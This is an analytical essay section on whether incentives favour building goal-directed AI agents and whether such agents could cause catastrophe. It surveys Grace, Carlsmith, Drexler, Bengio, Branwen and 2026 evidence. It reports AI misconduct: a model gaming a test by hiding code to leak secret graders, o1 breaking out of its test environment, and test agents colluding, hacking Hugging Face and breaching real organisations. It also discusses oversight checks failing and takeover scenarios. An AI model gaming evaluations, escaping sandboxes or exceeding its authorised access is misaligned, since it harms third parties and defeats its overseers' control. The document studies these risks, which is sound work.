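Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that people use "goal-directed" to mean several different things. One is utility maximisation, which means always choosing whatever scores highest on a single, consistent ranking of outcomes. A utility maximiser has a reason to seize almost any resource, because nearly everything could help a little. Grace suggests that economic pressure may favour a much milder form of goal-directedness.

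Her example of the milder kind is a system made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", designed so that they reliably keep a house tidy. She calls such systems weak pseudo-agents, and sees no pressure on them to become more consistent in pursuing their goals.

Grace accepts that businesses want some goal-directedness, because it saves them from deciding how to reach each objective. But she notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. If strong maximisers tend to produce nasty surprises, customers will want less than maximum agency. She expects demand for agency to exceed what is good for society, because other people bear some of the harm, but not to be very high.

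Hard goals partly answer Grace's objection. By her own account, a system made of reflexes would not find new and strange routes to its goal, or pursue it reliably in unfamiliar circumstances. Such a system is fine for tidying a house, but a cancer programme consists largely of unfamiliar circumstances. It would need a system closer to a utility maximiser, though perhaps still well short of one.

The argument from obstacles doesn't imply that a system that pursues a goal during a task still has goals once the task is over. Carlsmith's definition explicitly allows for a system that plans only when someone gives it a task and otherwise has no objectives. Barnett and Gillen themselves imagine a puzzle-solver that reads the aim of each puzzle and adopts it as its goal until the next one. They worry that such a system might mistake stray text for a new aim during a long job.

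Grace adds that only long-term goals give a system much reason to accumulate power. A player who cares only about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the game raising money for chess lessons. People plan years ahead but rarely a century ahead, so she doubts there is much economic incentive to train AI with very distant goals.

This is reassuring for most commercial work, but less so for hard goals, because a single task may last for years. An agent whose only goal is to finish a ten-year cancer programme would benefit from more money, more computing power and continued operation throughout those ten years. Developers could divide the programme into short tasks and give each to a fresh copy, but a person or a system would still have to manage the overall plan.

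### The evidence in late 2026

In January 2024, Barnett and Gillen judged that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was useful mainly for tasks similar to its training data, and that its goal-directed behaviour often broke down when it met new obstacles. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the knowledge or skill needed for single steps.

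That weakness has shrunk quickly. According to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR's estimate of the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. To complete four hours of a programmer's work without help, an agent usually has to notice its own mistakes and try something else, which is a modest version of what hard goals demand.

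The exact time horizons are much less certain than their trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. But the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of how long people take on the tasks were systematically off.

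Equal steps on the scale are also not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in the early years of the chart may therefore have come from an easier part of the scale.

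When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, which it detected more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests that would grade it. The cheating ruined the measurement, and it is also a small example of what Barnett and Gillen describe, because the system reached the outcome in a way its designers had neither foreseen nor wanted. It is weak evidence that the model has any lasting goal, because training that rewards passing tests could produce the same behaviour, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions may affect how often it happens.

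Most tasks on METR's chart have results that a computer can check, and progress looks different on other tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 20 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

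Results on real work are similar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the rise may come from researchers handing over different tasks. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

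Naam calculates that, at 80 percent success, agents inside OpenAI handle tasks of about 16 minutes and those inside Google about 9 minutes. Horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of that gap comes from METR's method, which times skilled people who don't specialise in the task. A specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even after a full tenfold correction, the benchmarks would still overstate the real horizons by three or four times.

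None of these systems comes close to running a project that takes years, so the evidence can't yet show whether hard goals require agents. It does bear on the claim that human direction slows research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI use probably accounted for most of the increase. Staff told METR that they were using AI mainly as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions still played a smaller part.

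If that is right, human-directed AI can already deliver a large speed-up, though far less than the factor of 30 that Barnett and Gillen have in mind. The estimate is shaky because it relies on tasks that are easy to check, and because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

At OpenAI, too, people still mostly choose what to work on. According to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models, although some who worked on the early stages of training had developed ideas jointly with its coding agent. One of them thought he was still better than the agent at judging which ideas were worth pursuing, but he wasn't at all sure how long that would last.

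## Whether narrow tools could achieve the same goals

A company that wanted to cure cancer without building an agent could buy specialised programs and let its scientists connect them, divide the planning among separate programs, or consult a very knowledgeable system that only answers questions. If one of these worked nearly as well as an agent and cost about as much, the argument's second premise would fail.

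### Specialised systems

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best-known success of a specialised system. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 the AI company DeepMind entered the second version of AlphaFold in a blind test on proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. For many of them, its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. DeepMind has since released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

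AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape without planning a project because every problem it receives has the same form, with a sequence of amino acids as the input and a shape as the output. DeepMind could also train it on about 170,000 known shapes, which experimenters had collected over decades. Few steps in a cancer programme have that many known answers to train on.

Predicting a protein's shape also leaves most of the work of drug development to people, who choose which protein to target, find a molecule that binds to it, and run the trials.

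More specialised programs could do some of these steps. Carlsmith notes that a program tuned heavily for one function can outperform a general one, just as the best dedicated cameras and flashlights outperform the ones in an iPhone. People carry iPhones anyway, because one device is more convenient than several. Specialised systems may also adapt badly when the task changes, and they can be harder to coordinate. Most people would rather have one personal assistant than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel.

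Much of the difficulty in a drug programme lies in coordinating the narrow tools. A toxicity result changes what the chemists should make, which changes what the trial should measure, and someone has to carry each finding from one tool to the next. With AlphaFold, a scientist does this. The other alternatives to a single agent differ mainly in who or what carries the findings between tools.

A company could also keep the agent and narrow its skills. It seems to Carlsmith that an agent that was very good at one kind of research but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy would be much less dangerous and about as useful for curing cancer. Barnett and Gillen would object that hard goals involve many kinds of obstacle, including reluctant suppliers. But the company could have its staff deal with the suppliers and accept some delay.

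### Many bounded services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offers a way to get general ability without a general agent. He suggests thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services that perform tasks, rather than as a single mind pursuing a goal. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, explains that each service delivers a bounded result, using bounded resources in bounded time, and may be superhuman at its own task.

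A translation service receives a document and a fixed amount of computing time, returns the translation, and stops. It would gain little by acquiring more computers or preventing anyone from switching it off, because the job ends in a few seconds.

The general ability belongs to the collection of services as a whole. A customer with an unfamiliar problem can divide it into tasks for existing services, and if no service fits, other services can develop one. In Drexler's account, the collection can therefore grow to cover almost any task, including AI research, without any one system improving itself.

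Drexler allows that people may build agents. EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes him calling them "a class of service-providing products" and denying that they are a necessary engine of progress. According to *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he later wrote that the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated".

This only partly answers the incentive argument. Even if progress does not depend on agents, people may still want to buy them. A drug company could use bounded services for all of its chemistry and still pay for an agent to run the programme.

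A cancer programme is also harder to divide into services than a translation job, because the parts change with every setback. Someone could call a planning service each month, show it the latest results and ask for the next month's tasks. Each call would be bounded, but together the calls would work towards a cure for years, with records carried forward from each to the next. Unless a manager thinks hard about each plan and rejects some, the sequence behaves much like an agent.

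AI development since 2019 has gone against the idea of building a separate system for each task. Developers now mostly train one general model on a huge range of text and then adapt it. Carlsmith cited GPT-3, which OpenAI later adapted for programming, as a possible early sign of this pattern. Companies can still sell such a model as a set of bounded services, but a customer can ask the underlying general model to do something else.

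### The modular strategist

Carlsmith considers a company that wants to automate the long-term planning its chief executive does. It could assemble the strategist from four kinds of module:

- One predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings.
- Another generates plans that the earnings module expects to do well.
- Another predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical.
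- Another breaks the plan into smaller tasks and assigns them to further systems.

None of these modules has the goal of making the company rich. The earnings module, for instance, just answers the same type of question repeatedly. The company can also put people between the modules, perhaps by replacing the third one with a panel of human judges. Carlsmith thinks this could be a useful check and reduce the economy's reliance on fully automated agents.

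Together, however, the modules use a model of how the world works to make and carry out plans for high earnings, as the company designed them to do. Carlsmith counts the combination as a planning agent with strategic awareness.

The combination can also go wrong when every module works fairly well. Suppose the generator produces a million plans, 1 percent of them are illegal, and the legal module misses one illegal plan in a hundred. Then 100 illegal plans get through, along with about 990,000 legal ones. If the system picked at random from these, it would almost never pick an illegal plan. But it picks the plan with the highest predicted earnings, and a plan may earn more because it breaks the law. The better the generator is at searching, the more reliably it will find illegal plans that the legal module misses.

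A human panel would be slow, and it would have blind spots too, though perhaps different ones. Carlsmith expects that as AI gets faster and more sophisticated, people will increasingly slow down the systems they are part of, and companies will be under pressure to automate the work those people do. He adds that if a person's contribution does not really constrain what the whole system does, it may not matter whether a person or an AI makes it. A company could therefore have a person approve every plan and still have built an agent, if the approval does not really constrain the system.

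### A scientist that does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system with broad knowledge of the world but no goals in it. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, helped develop the neural-network methods that today's AI relies on.

The Scientist AI proposal divides agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Affordances are what a system can do in the world. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, such as a chess program's preference for winning. The proposal claims that a system needs all three to pose a serious risk of escaping human control. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it would have no preferred outcomes and could only report probabilities.

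It would have two parts. A *world model* would generate theories about causes and effects that explain the available data, and give each theory a weight. An *inference machine* would use the weighted theories to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues describe this without equations, but the weight they have in mind is:

P(T | D) ∝ 2<sup>−L(T)</sup> × P(D | T)

Here *T* is a theory, *D* is the data, and *L(T)* is the number of bits it takes to write the theory down. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A theory gets more weight if it makes the data likely and if it is short. If two theories fit the data equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight. To find the probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X*, the inference machine averages over all the theories:

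P(Y | X, D) = Σ<sub>T</sub> P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

Suppose two theories explain equally well why patients improved on a new drug, but one implies that 2 percent of future patients will suffer liver damage and the other implies 40 percent. If the theories have equal weight, Scientist AI would estimate the risk at 21 percent. A neural network trained in the usual way might fit only one theory and give an estimate of 2 percent with high confidence.

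Scientist AI would help with research by proposing experiments for people to carry out or simulate, favouring those likely to reduce its uncertainty the most. If two theories both predict that mice will tolerate a drug, testing it on mice would not help to choose between them. If one theory predicts that mice will certainly develop liver damage and the other predicts that they certainly won't, the test would provide one bit of information and settle the question. The scientists would add the result to the data, Scientist AI would update its weights, and the cycle would start again.

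Bengio and colleagues point out that a system that only answers questions can still influence the world, because people act on its answers. A forecast that a candidate will lose might cause the loss. Users could therefore ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. The system would also keep no memory between questions in which a long-term goal could persist. Another copy could check whether an answer was too dangerous to release, or estimate the risk of an action that another company's agent proposed.

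Most of this was still a plan when Bengio and colleagues published it. Researchers had tried the proposed inference methods only on theories about particular subjects that were short enough for a neural network far smaller than a frontier model to generate. Nobody can check every possible theory, so the average might leave out the best one. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues proposed adapting an existing language model to screen other systems' actions, which would offer weaker assurances. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to pursue the research.

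A finished Scientist AI would also make agents easier to build. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer with other software, and include the results in the next question. *Tools want to become agents* suggests how this might happen without anyone intending it. A user asks a tool for the best plan using everything the user controls. That includes the AI itself, one of the user's most valuable resources, so the best plan may well give the AI more to do.

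Bengio and colleagues suggest technical safeguards, laws and treaties against such uses. They do not present Scientist AI as a permanent substitute for agents, because they think a safe superintelligent agent might one day be needed to defend against a rogue one.

### Why agents might win

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that agents will outperform tools both commercially and intellectually. His commercial argument starts from Amdahl's law, by which one slow step limits the speed of a whole project. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, improving the program can at most double its speed. A firm might therefore replace the person with an AI, even one that is worse in other respects.

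People can also stop being useful as supervisors. Branwen describes this happening in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves suggested by several programs. By around 2007, many games were won because the opponent made a human mistake, such as a slip of the mouse. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves.

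Branwen also argues that customers want results. They would rather make money than get good advice about shares, and would rather reach their destination than get directions.

Speed matters much less in a laboratory than on a trading floor. Suppose an experiment takes 90 days and a scientist needs three days to review and approve the AI's proposal. Removing the scientist shortens the cycle from 93 days to 90, or by about 3 percent. The goals people most often cite in favour of powerful AI, such as new medicines, are therefore among those that keeping a person in charge would delay least. The delay would grow if the AI proposed thousands of experiments at once, but the laboratory could hire more scientists.

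Branwen claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools even at answering questions, because learning and reasoning involve choices, such as which parts of a problem to concentrate on, how long to work on it and which data to learn from. AlphaGo first learned Go by predicting the moves in human games, which brought it to about professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never came up in the human games.

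Choosing data well can save a lot of effort. A researcher looking for the lowest toxic dose of a drug among 1,000 possible doses may need hundreds of tests to find it exactly by testing doses at random, but only about ten by starting in the middle and halving the range each time.

Branwen also offers a short proof that agents can always do at least as well as tools. An agent that chooses not to act is just a tool, so an agent can always match a tool and can do better whenever acting helps. Branwen notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also doesn't account for mistakes the agent may make while learning this, and a hospital might pay more for a system that cannot act at all than for one that has probably learned when not to.

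A bigger problem is that Branwen uses "agent" very broadly. A translation program that gives more weight to the important words in a sentence is making choices in Branwen's sense, but it still leaves every action to people. Much of the essay's evidence therefore shows that good tools make choices internally, which Drexler and Bengio could accept. Similarly, a program that only names the next toxic dose to test would still need only about ten tests if a technician performed them all. The saving comes from choosing the tests, and the same would be true of Scientist AI's experiments.

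The argument is much stronger where a system has to learn from millions of its own attempts. Nobody could carry out every trial movement of a robot arm by hand, or type every command that a programming agent tries during training, so a developer who refuses to let the system act would probably end up with a less capable one. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that developers cannot get docile tools just by wanting them, because training that makes AI more effective also makes it more like an agent. It cites an early case in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

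### What buyers choose

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the largest study so far of the functions that AI agents can call. Merlin Stein collected 177,436 of these functions, such as ones that search the internet or send emails. Stein calls them tools, but they are closer to plug-ins for agents than to AI that leaves people to act.

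Stein gathered the plug-ins from public packages that follow the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them by what they do. Fourteen people each checked a sample of 100 and agreed with its classification 81 percent of the time. For about a fifth of the packages, Stein could also count downloads between November 2024 and February 2026.

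| What the plug-in does | Share of published plug-ins | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Reads or fetches information | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Analyses information | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Changes something, for example by editing a file or sending an email | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Developers published more plug-ins that inform than plug-ins that act, but users mostly downloaded the ones that act. The share of downloads going to plug-ins that act rose from 27 to 65 percent over 16 months, and from 21 to 71 percent among plug-ins from registered companies. The number of packages that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

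Branwen predicted this pattern, but everyone in the data had already decided to use an agent, so the figures don't show how many laboratories would rather have another AlphaFold. Downloads are also only a rough measure of use, because they count installations and Stein credits each one to every plug-in in the package. Software and IT packages received 90 percent of the downloads and packages for scientific research only 3 percent, so the trend mostly describes programmers, who can usually undo an agent's mistakes.

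An agent that uses plug-ins to act doesn't necessarily act alone, either. Stein cites a survey of organisations that use agents, in which 68 percent restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. In the occupations where mistakes are most serious, plug-ins tended to support the less risky parts of the job. Medical plug-ins, for example, processed images but didn't authorise prescriptions. Buyers seem to want AI that acts, but many still want to limit what it does unsupervised.

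### Cannot, later, or at higher cost

People who say that hard goals need agents may mean that tools cannot achieve them, that tools would take longer, or that tools would cost more.

The claim that tools cannot achieve hard goals is difficult to defend, because the people using the tools can do the planning. The Manhattan Project succeeded with human planners and no AI. No tool has cured cancer, but scientists with ever better tools might. Barnett and Gillen's argument about obstacles shows that something must keep track of the goal and respond to surprises, but a research team could do that.

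Narrow tools would much more plausibly take longer to achieve the same goals than fail to achieve them. The delay creates an incentive to build more capable AI only if somebody loses by it, and usually somebody does. If a drug would earn $1 billion a year until its patent expires, and working with tools delays its launch by two years, the company loses $2 billion in sales. A patient who needs the drug may lose far more, and a government may lose an arms race.

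The incentive argument requires only that tools cost more than an agent, counting the cost of delay, by more than the builder would pay to avoid the agent's risks. If a cure cost $2 billion with an agent and $2.1 billion with tools, a modest fear of lawsuits might lead the company to choose tools. If tools raised the cost to $10 billion, few companies would choose them. Nobody has measured the difference for a hard goal, and a working Scientist AI could shrink it.

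The difference between tools and agents probably varies a lot between fields. It should be fairly small in drug development, where progress is limited by the time it takes to run experiments on cells and mice and trials in patients. It should be larger in cyber defence and AI research, where experiments run on computers and a person who has to approve each step may well be the slowest part. The strongest pressure to replace tools with agents may therefore come from the race to build better AI, with the search for cures adding much less.

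## Whether an AI able to achieve hard goals would be able to cause a catastrophe

The argument's third premise is that an AI able to achieve hard goals is past the danger threshold, meaning it could cause a catastrophe if it were misaligned. Curing cancer is very different from overpowering a government, so anyone defending the premise needs a reason to think that an AI able to do the first could also do the second. It also matters how much of what people want from AI requires a system past the threshold.

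### A simple model

Suppose a single number from 0 to 100 describes how capable an AI is, and each goal has a minimum score an AI needs to achieve it. The figures here are only illustrative.

| Goal | Capability it takes | Value to the builder |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' questions | 20 | $100 billion |
| Doing routine office work | 40 | $300 billion |
| Finding better drugs for one cancer | 55 | $50 billion |
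| Curing most cancers | 70 | $200 billion |
| Automating AI research | 80 | $350 billion |

Suppose the danger threshold is at 60. Two of the goals, worth $550 billion together, lie above it. For the argument to work, crossing the threshold must add a lot of value. Showing that some valued goal lies above it is not enough, because that goal might be worth only a dollar, and nobody would build a dangerous system for a dollar. The added value is the difference between what the builder could earn by crossing the threshold and what it could earn by staying below.

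If getting from 60 to 80 costs $300 billion and brings in $550 billion, it may still not be worthwhile, because the builder might be able to earn much of that money without crossing the threshold. Perhaps scientists using weaker AI would find the same cures a few years later, earning the builder $150 billion of the $200 billion. Perhaps people using weaker AI could also do enough AI research to earn $250 billion of the $350 billion. Crossing would then add only $150 billion, half of what it costs, even though both goals are still above the threshold and valuable.

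The position of the threshold matters just as much.

| Danger threshold | Value of the goals below it | Value of the goals above it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $100 billion | $900 billion |
| 60 | $450 billion | $550 billion |
| 75 | $650 billion | $350 billion |
| 90 | $1,000 billion | $0 |

If the capability needed to cause a catastrophe were 90, an AI could achieve everything on the list and still be unable to cause one, so the third premise would be false. If it were 75, an AI could cure most cancers without being able to cause a catastrophe, but an AI capable enough to automate AI research would be able to cause one.

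The word "eventually" makes the argument's conclusion easier to reach. A developer will probably start with the goals below the threshold, because they take less capability. Once AI has met those goals, all the remaining ones lie above the threshold, and a developer that wants to offer something new has to cross it. On this view, even a large supply of safe and profitable work only delays the crossing.

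That reasoning assumes a fixed list of goals. But people keep finding new uses for existing abilities, so the safe goals may never run out. The list can also lose its hardest goals, for instance if scientists with good tools cure cancer before anyone builds a dangerous system, and the threshold can move.

The weakest part of the model is its use of a single number for capability. This puts the ability to cure diseases and the ability to conquer on the same scale, which would mean that an AI that scored 70 in medicine would score 70 in everything else. Whether that is roughly right depends on how much the skills overlap.

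### Why the skills might overlap

Barnett and Gillen argue that the goal-directedness and general capability an AI needs for hard tasks are also enough for it to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. They don't think the AI has to be superintelligent. They reason that an AI that keeps overcoming novel and varied obstacles can probably overcome some that its designers never meant it to, including ones people put in its way on purpose.

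Running a large scientific project, with its budgets and negotiations, also takes much the same abilities as building up influence.

The AI would not need every dangerous skill at the start. Barnett and Gillen suggest that a misaligned AI with enough freedom could do research to improve itself, run more copies and acquire resources. If so, the ability to do research matters most, because the AI could use it to gain the other skills. They admit that any particular story about how this would happen is too specific to be accurate.

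The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that a deep understanding of reality always has both good and bad uses. Quantum mechanics led to much of modern medicine and electronics, but also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Nielsen says people could not have had the benefits without the dangers. On this view, an AI that understood biology well enough to cure most diseases would also know a great deal about how to cause them.

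Nielsen is mostly worried about people using such knowledge, and he thinks the danger remains even if AI never escapes anyone's control. That suggests AI could enable a catastrophe through misuse at a lower level of capability than through misalignment, because a malicious user can supply the planning and ambition and needs only expertise from the AI. The incentive argument is about misaligned systems, which would have to supply all three themselves. Nielsen is also discussing AI that outperforms people in most domains and can act in the physical world, which may be far more capability than curing cancer requires.

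### Access and numbers

The point at which an AI becomes dangerous depends on its access as well as its skill. Barnett and Gillen ask only why a powerful AI could defeat humanity "given moderate levels of freedom".

The number of AI systems matters too. The world has had many brilliant scientists, some with terrible intentions, but none has been able to take it over alone. A million copies of one such scientist, working day and night and sharing what they learn, would be more like a rival country. Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects the number of AI systems to grow quickly. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he said that if progress continues as it has since 2018, the world could have billions of AI systems in four years that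 outperform the best humans at everything.

A developer could therefore keep a capable system below the danger threshold by limiting its access and the number of copies, but these limits would also make the system less useful. A cancer programme needs laboratories and a budget, and it goes faster with a thousand experiments running at once. In the simple model, if a restricted system still earned $150 billion of the $200 billion from cures, the developer would have little reason to lift the restrictions. If it earned only $20 billion, the pressure to lift them would be considerable.

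### People would have AI too

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), the Harvard computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that a misaligned AI would face opponents with AI of their own. They say a powerful AI pursuing its own long-term goals should be compared with people who use AI systems for short-term tasks, such as writing code or analysing data, and not with unaided people.

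Barak and Edelman think an AI with long-term goals would have no decisive advantage, because the world is chaotic and superior reasoning helps less the further ahead one plans. For example, a supercomputer easily beats a person at forecasting rain three days from now, but neither can predict whether it will rain on a given day next year. Chess has no hidden information and its rules never change, so the fact that people have little left to add to a chess program is weaker evidence that the same would be true in politics or war.

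This is a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI carries out a flawless plan over decades. It is less reassuring about a conflict lasting a few days, where short-term skill matters most and the side that waits for human approval may be too slow. It also depends on people being able to trust their own AI. If the defenders used copies of the misaligned system, or systems trained the same way, their AI might have the same fault.

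Nielsen thinks sceptics' best objection is a version of this one. They can argue that society usually lets people innovate and deals with problems as they appear, using regulators, the police and, in future, AI. He agrees that this works for nearly all inventions and expects it to keep working in the short term, but he worries that AI may improve faster than institutions can adapt. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, wrongly told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

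Nielsen also gives an example that counts against his pessimism. Some biologists were working towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, until they realised that these might evade immune systems and spread unchecked. They publicly abandoned the work before anyone had made one.

In the simple model, better defences raise the danger threshold. Suppose the best AI scores 40 and gains 10 points a year, while the threshold is at 60 and rises by 4 points a year. The gap of 20 points closes by 6 a year, so AI crosses the threshold in a little over three years. If defences improved by 10 points a year, AI would never cross it. But if automating AI research suddenly raised AI's gains to 30 points a year, AI would cross in about nine months. Nielsen and the sceptics disagree largely about these rates.

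### Science and the seizure of power

Being good at science seems to be different from being good at gaining power, which depends on things like loyalty, timing and other people's willingness to go along. The physicists who built the atomic bomb, for example, did not take over the United States. Barak and Edelman also note that human leaders are rarely as exceptional intellectually as leading scientists.

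An AI that has solved many hard problems in biology might never have faced an opponent trying to beat it. A tumour may become resistant to a drug, but it doesn't study the scientist's habits. Barnett and Gillen acknowledge this difference when they describe adversarial settings, in which other agents look for the strategies that an AI has least experience with.

Barnett and Gillen's best answer is that they are talking about whole projects. The Manhattan Project needed physicists, but it also needed people who could run factories, keep secrets and deal with Congress, so an AI that could carry it out alone would have many of the same skills. The bomb also shifted power between countries, whatever its inventors wanted. An AI that could invent a decisive weapon, and had the means to build it, might not need to be good at politics.

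This answer depends on the AI doing the whole project, so it doesn't apply when a company leaves the negotiating to its staff. The overlap is most plausible for the autonomous systems that Barnett and Gillen have in mind, and much less plausible for a system that excels at only one kind of research.

### Mathematics in 2026

Barnett and Gillen's examples of hard tasks include proving Fermat's Last Theorem, and AI has since produced mathematics of that kind. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote out its full result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

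On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI says the results without one could contain errors. The number of new theorems may therefore be smaller than 722.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude has been checked much more closely. In the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers who maintain Lean's library of mathematics certified both the statement and the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann Hypothesis, rather than an easier statement that resembles it. Two of the programs that accepted the proof come with a proof that they cannot accept a false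 one. The volunteers ran these checks on an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code.

The computer checks leave very little doubt, but official recognition will take longer. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that on November 22 the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

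People, including Alpöge, also don't fully understand the proof yet, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Their understanding is improving, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that Anthropic has used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

None of these results caused a catastrophe, but how much we can learn from that depends on what we expected. Suppose someone thought at the start of 2026 that there was a 50 percent chance that the best mathematical systems were past the danger threshold, and that a system past it had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within the year. A year without one should lower their 50 percent only to about 47. If they had instead put the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent, their 50 percent should fall to about 9. A year without a catastrophe is therefore strong evidence only against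 the view that one was almost certain.

The systems' work is more informative. Like Fermat's Last Theorem, these problems were far less varied than a cancer programme, and Lean could check each step immediately. Claude also had human help. Techno-Science says that Alpöge worked with it for about six weeks and chose which directions to pursue, although Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

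Barnett and Gillen thought that a mathematical AI would face varied obstacles, such as explaining complicated results to people, perhaps by inventing new notation. Claude could prove the Riemann Hypothesis before anyone had worked out how to explain such results. Either their list of hard tasks was too broad, or a system can do some hard tasks without the range of abilities that would make it dangerous. Both possibilities weaken the argument that an AI able to achieve hard goals would be able to cause a catastrophe.

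The proof is also a reason not to put all goals on one scale. Mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis for 167 years, and International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that it has no immediate practical applications. AI proved it before AI could do most office jobs reliably.

### The break-ins

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought these agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

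The attack took place on July 11–13, and OpenAI did not discover until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents took over the cluster of computers running their evaluation, according to the introduction to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. The breach was serious, but it came nowhere near threatening human control of the world.

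Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on July 30. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the company had set up some tests incorrectly and that its models had broken into three real organisations since April. One of the models released malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* mentions another case, in which a Claude agent tried to add harmful code to a public software package during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

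These incidents support part of Barnett and Gillen's argument. The agents at Hugging Face had a goal, ran into barriers people had built, and got past them. They also worked together in large numbers, which a single agent's test scores would not have predicted. Their skills surprised two of the companies with the most experience of AI.

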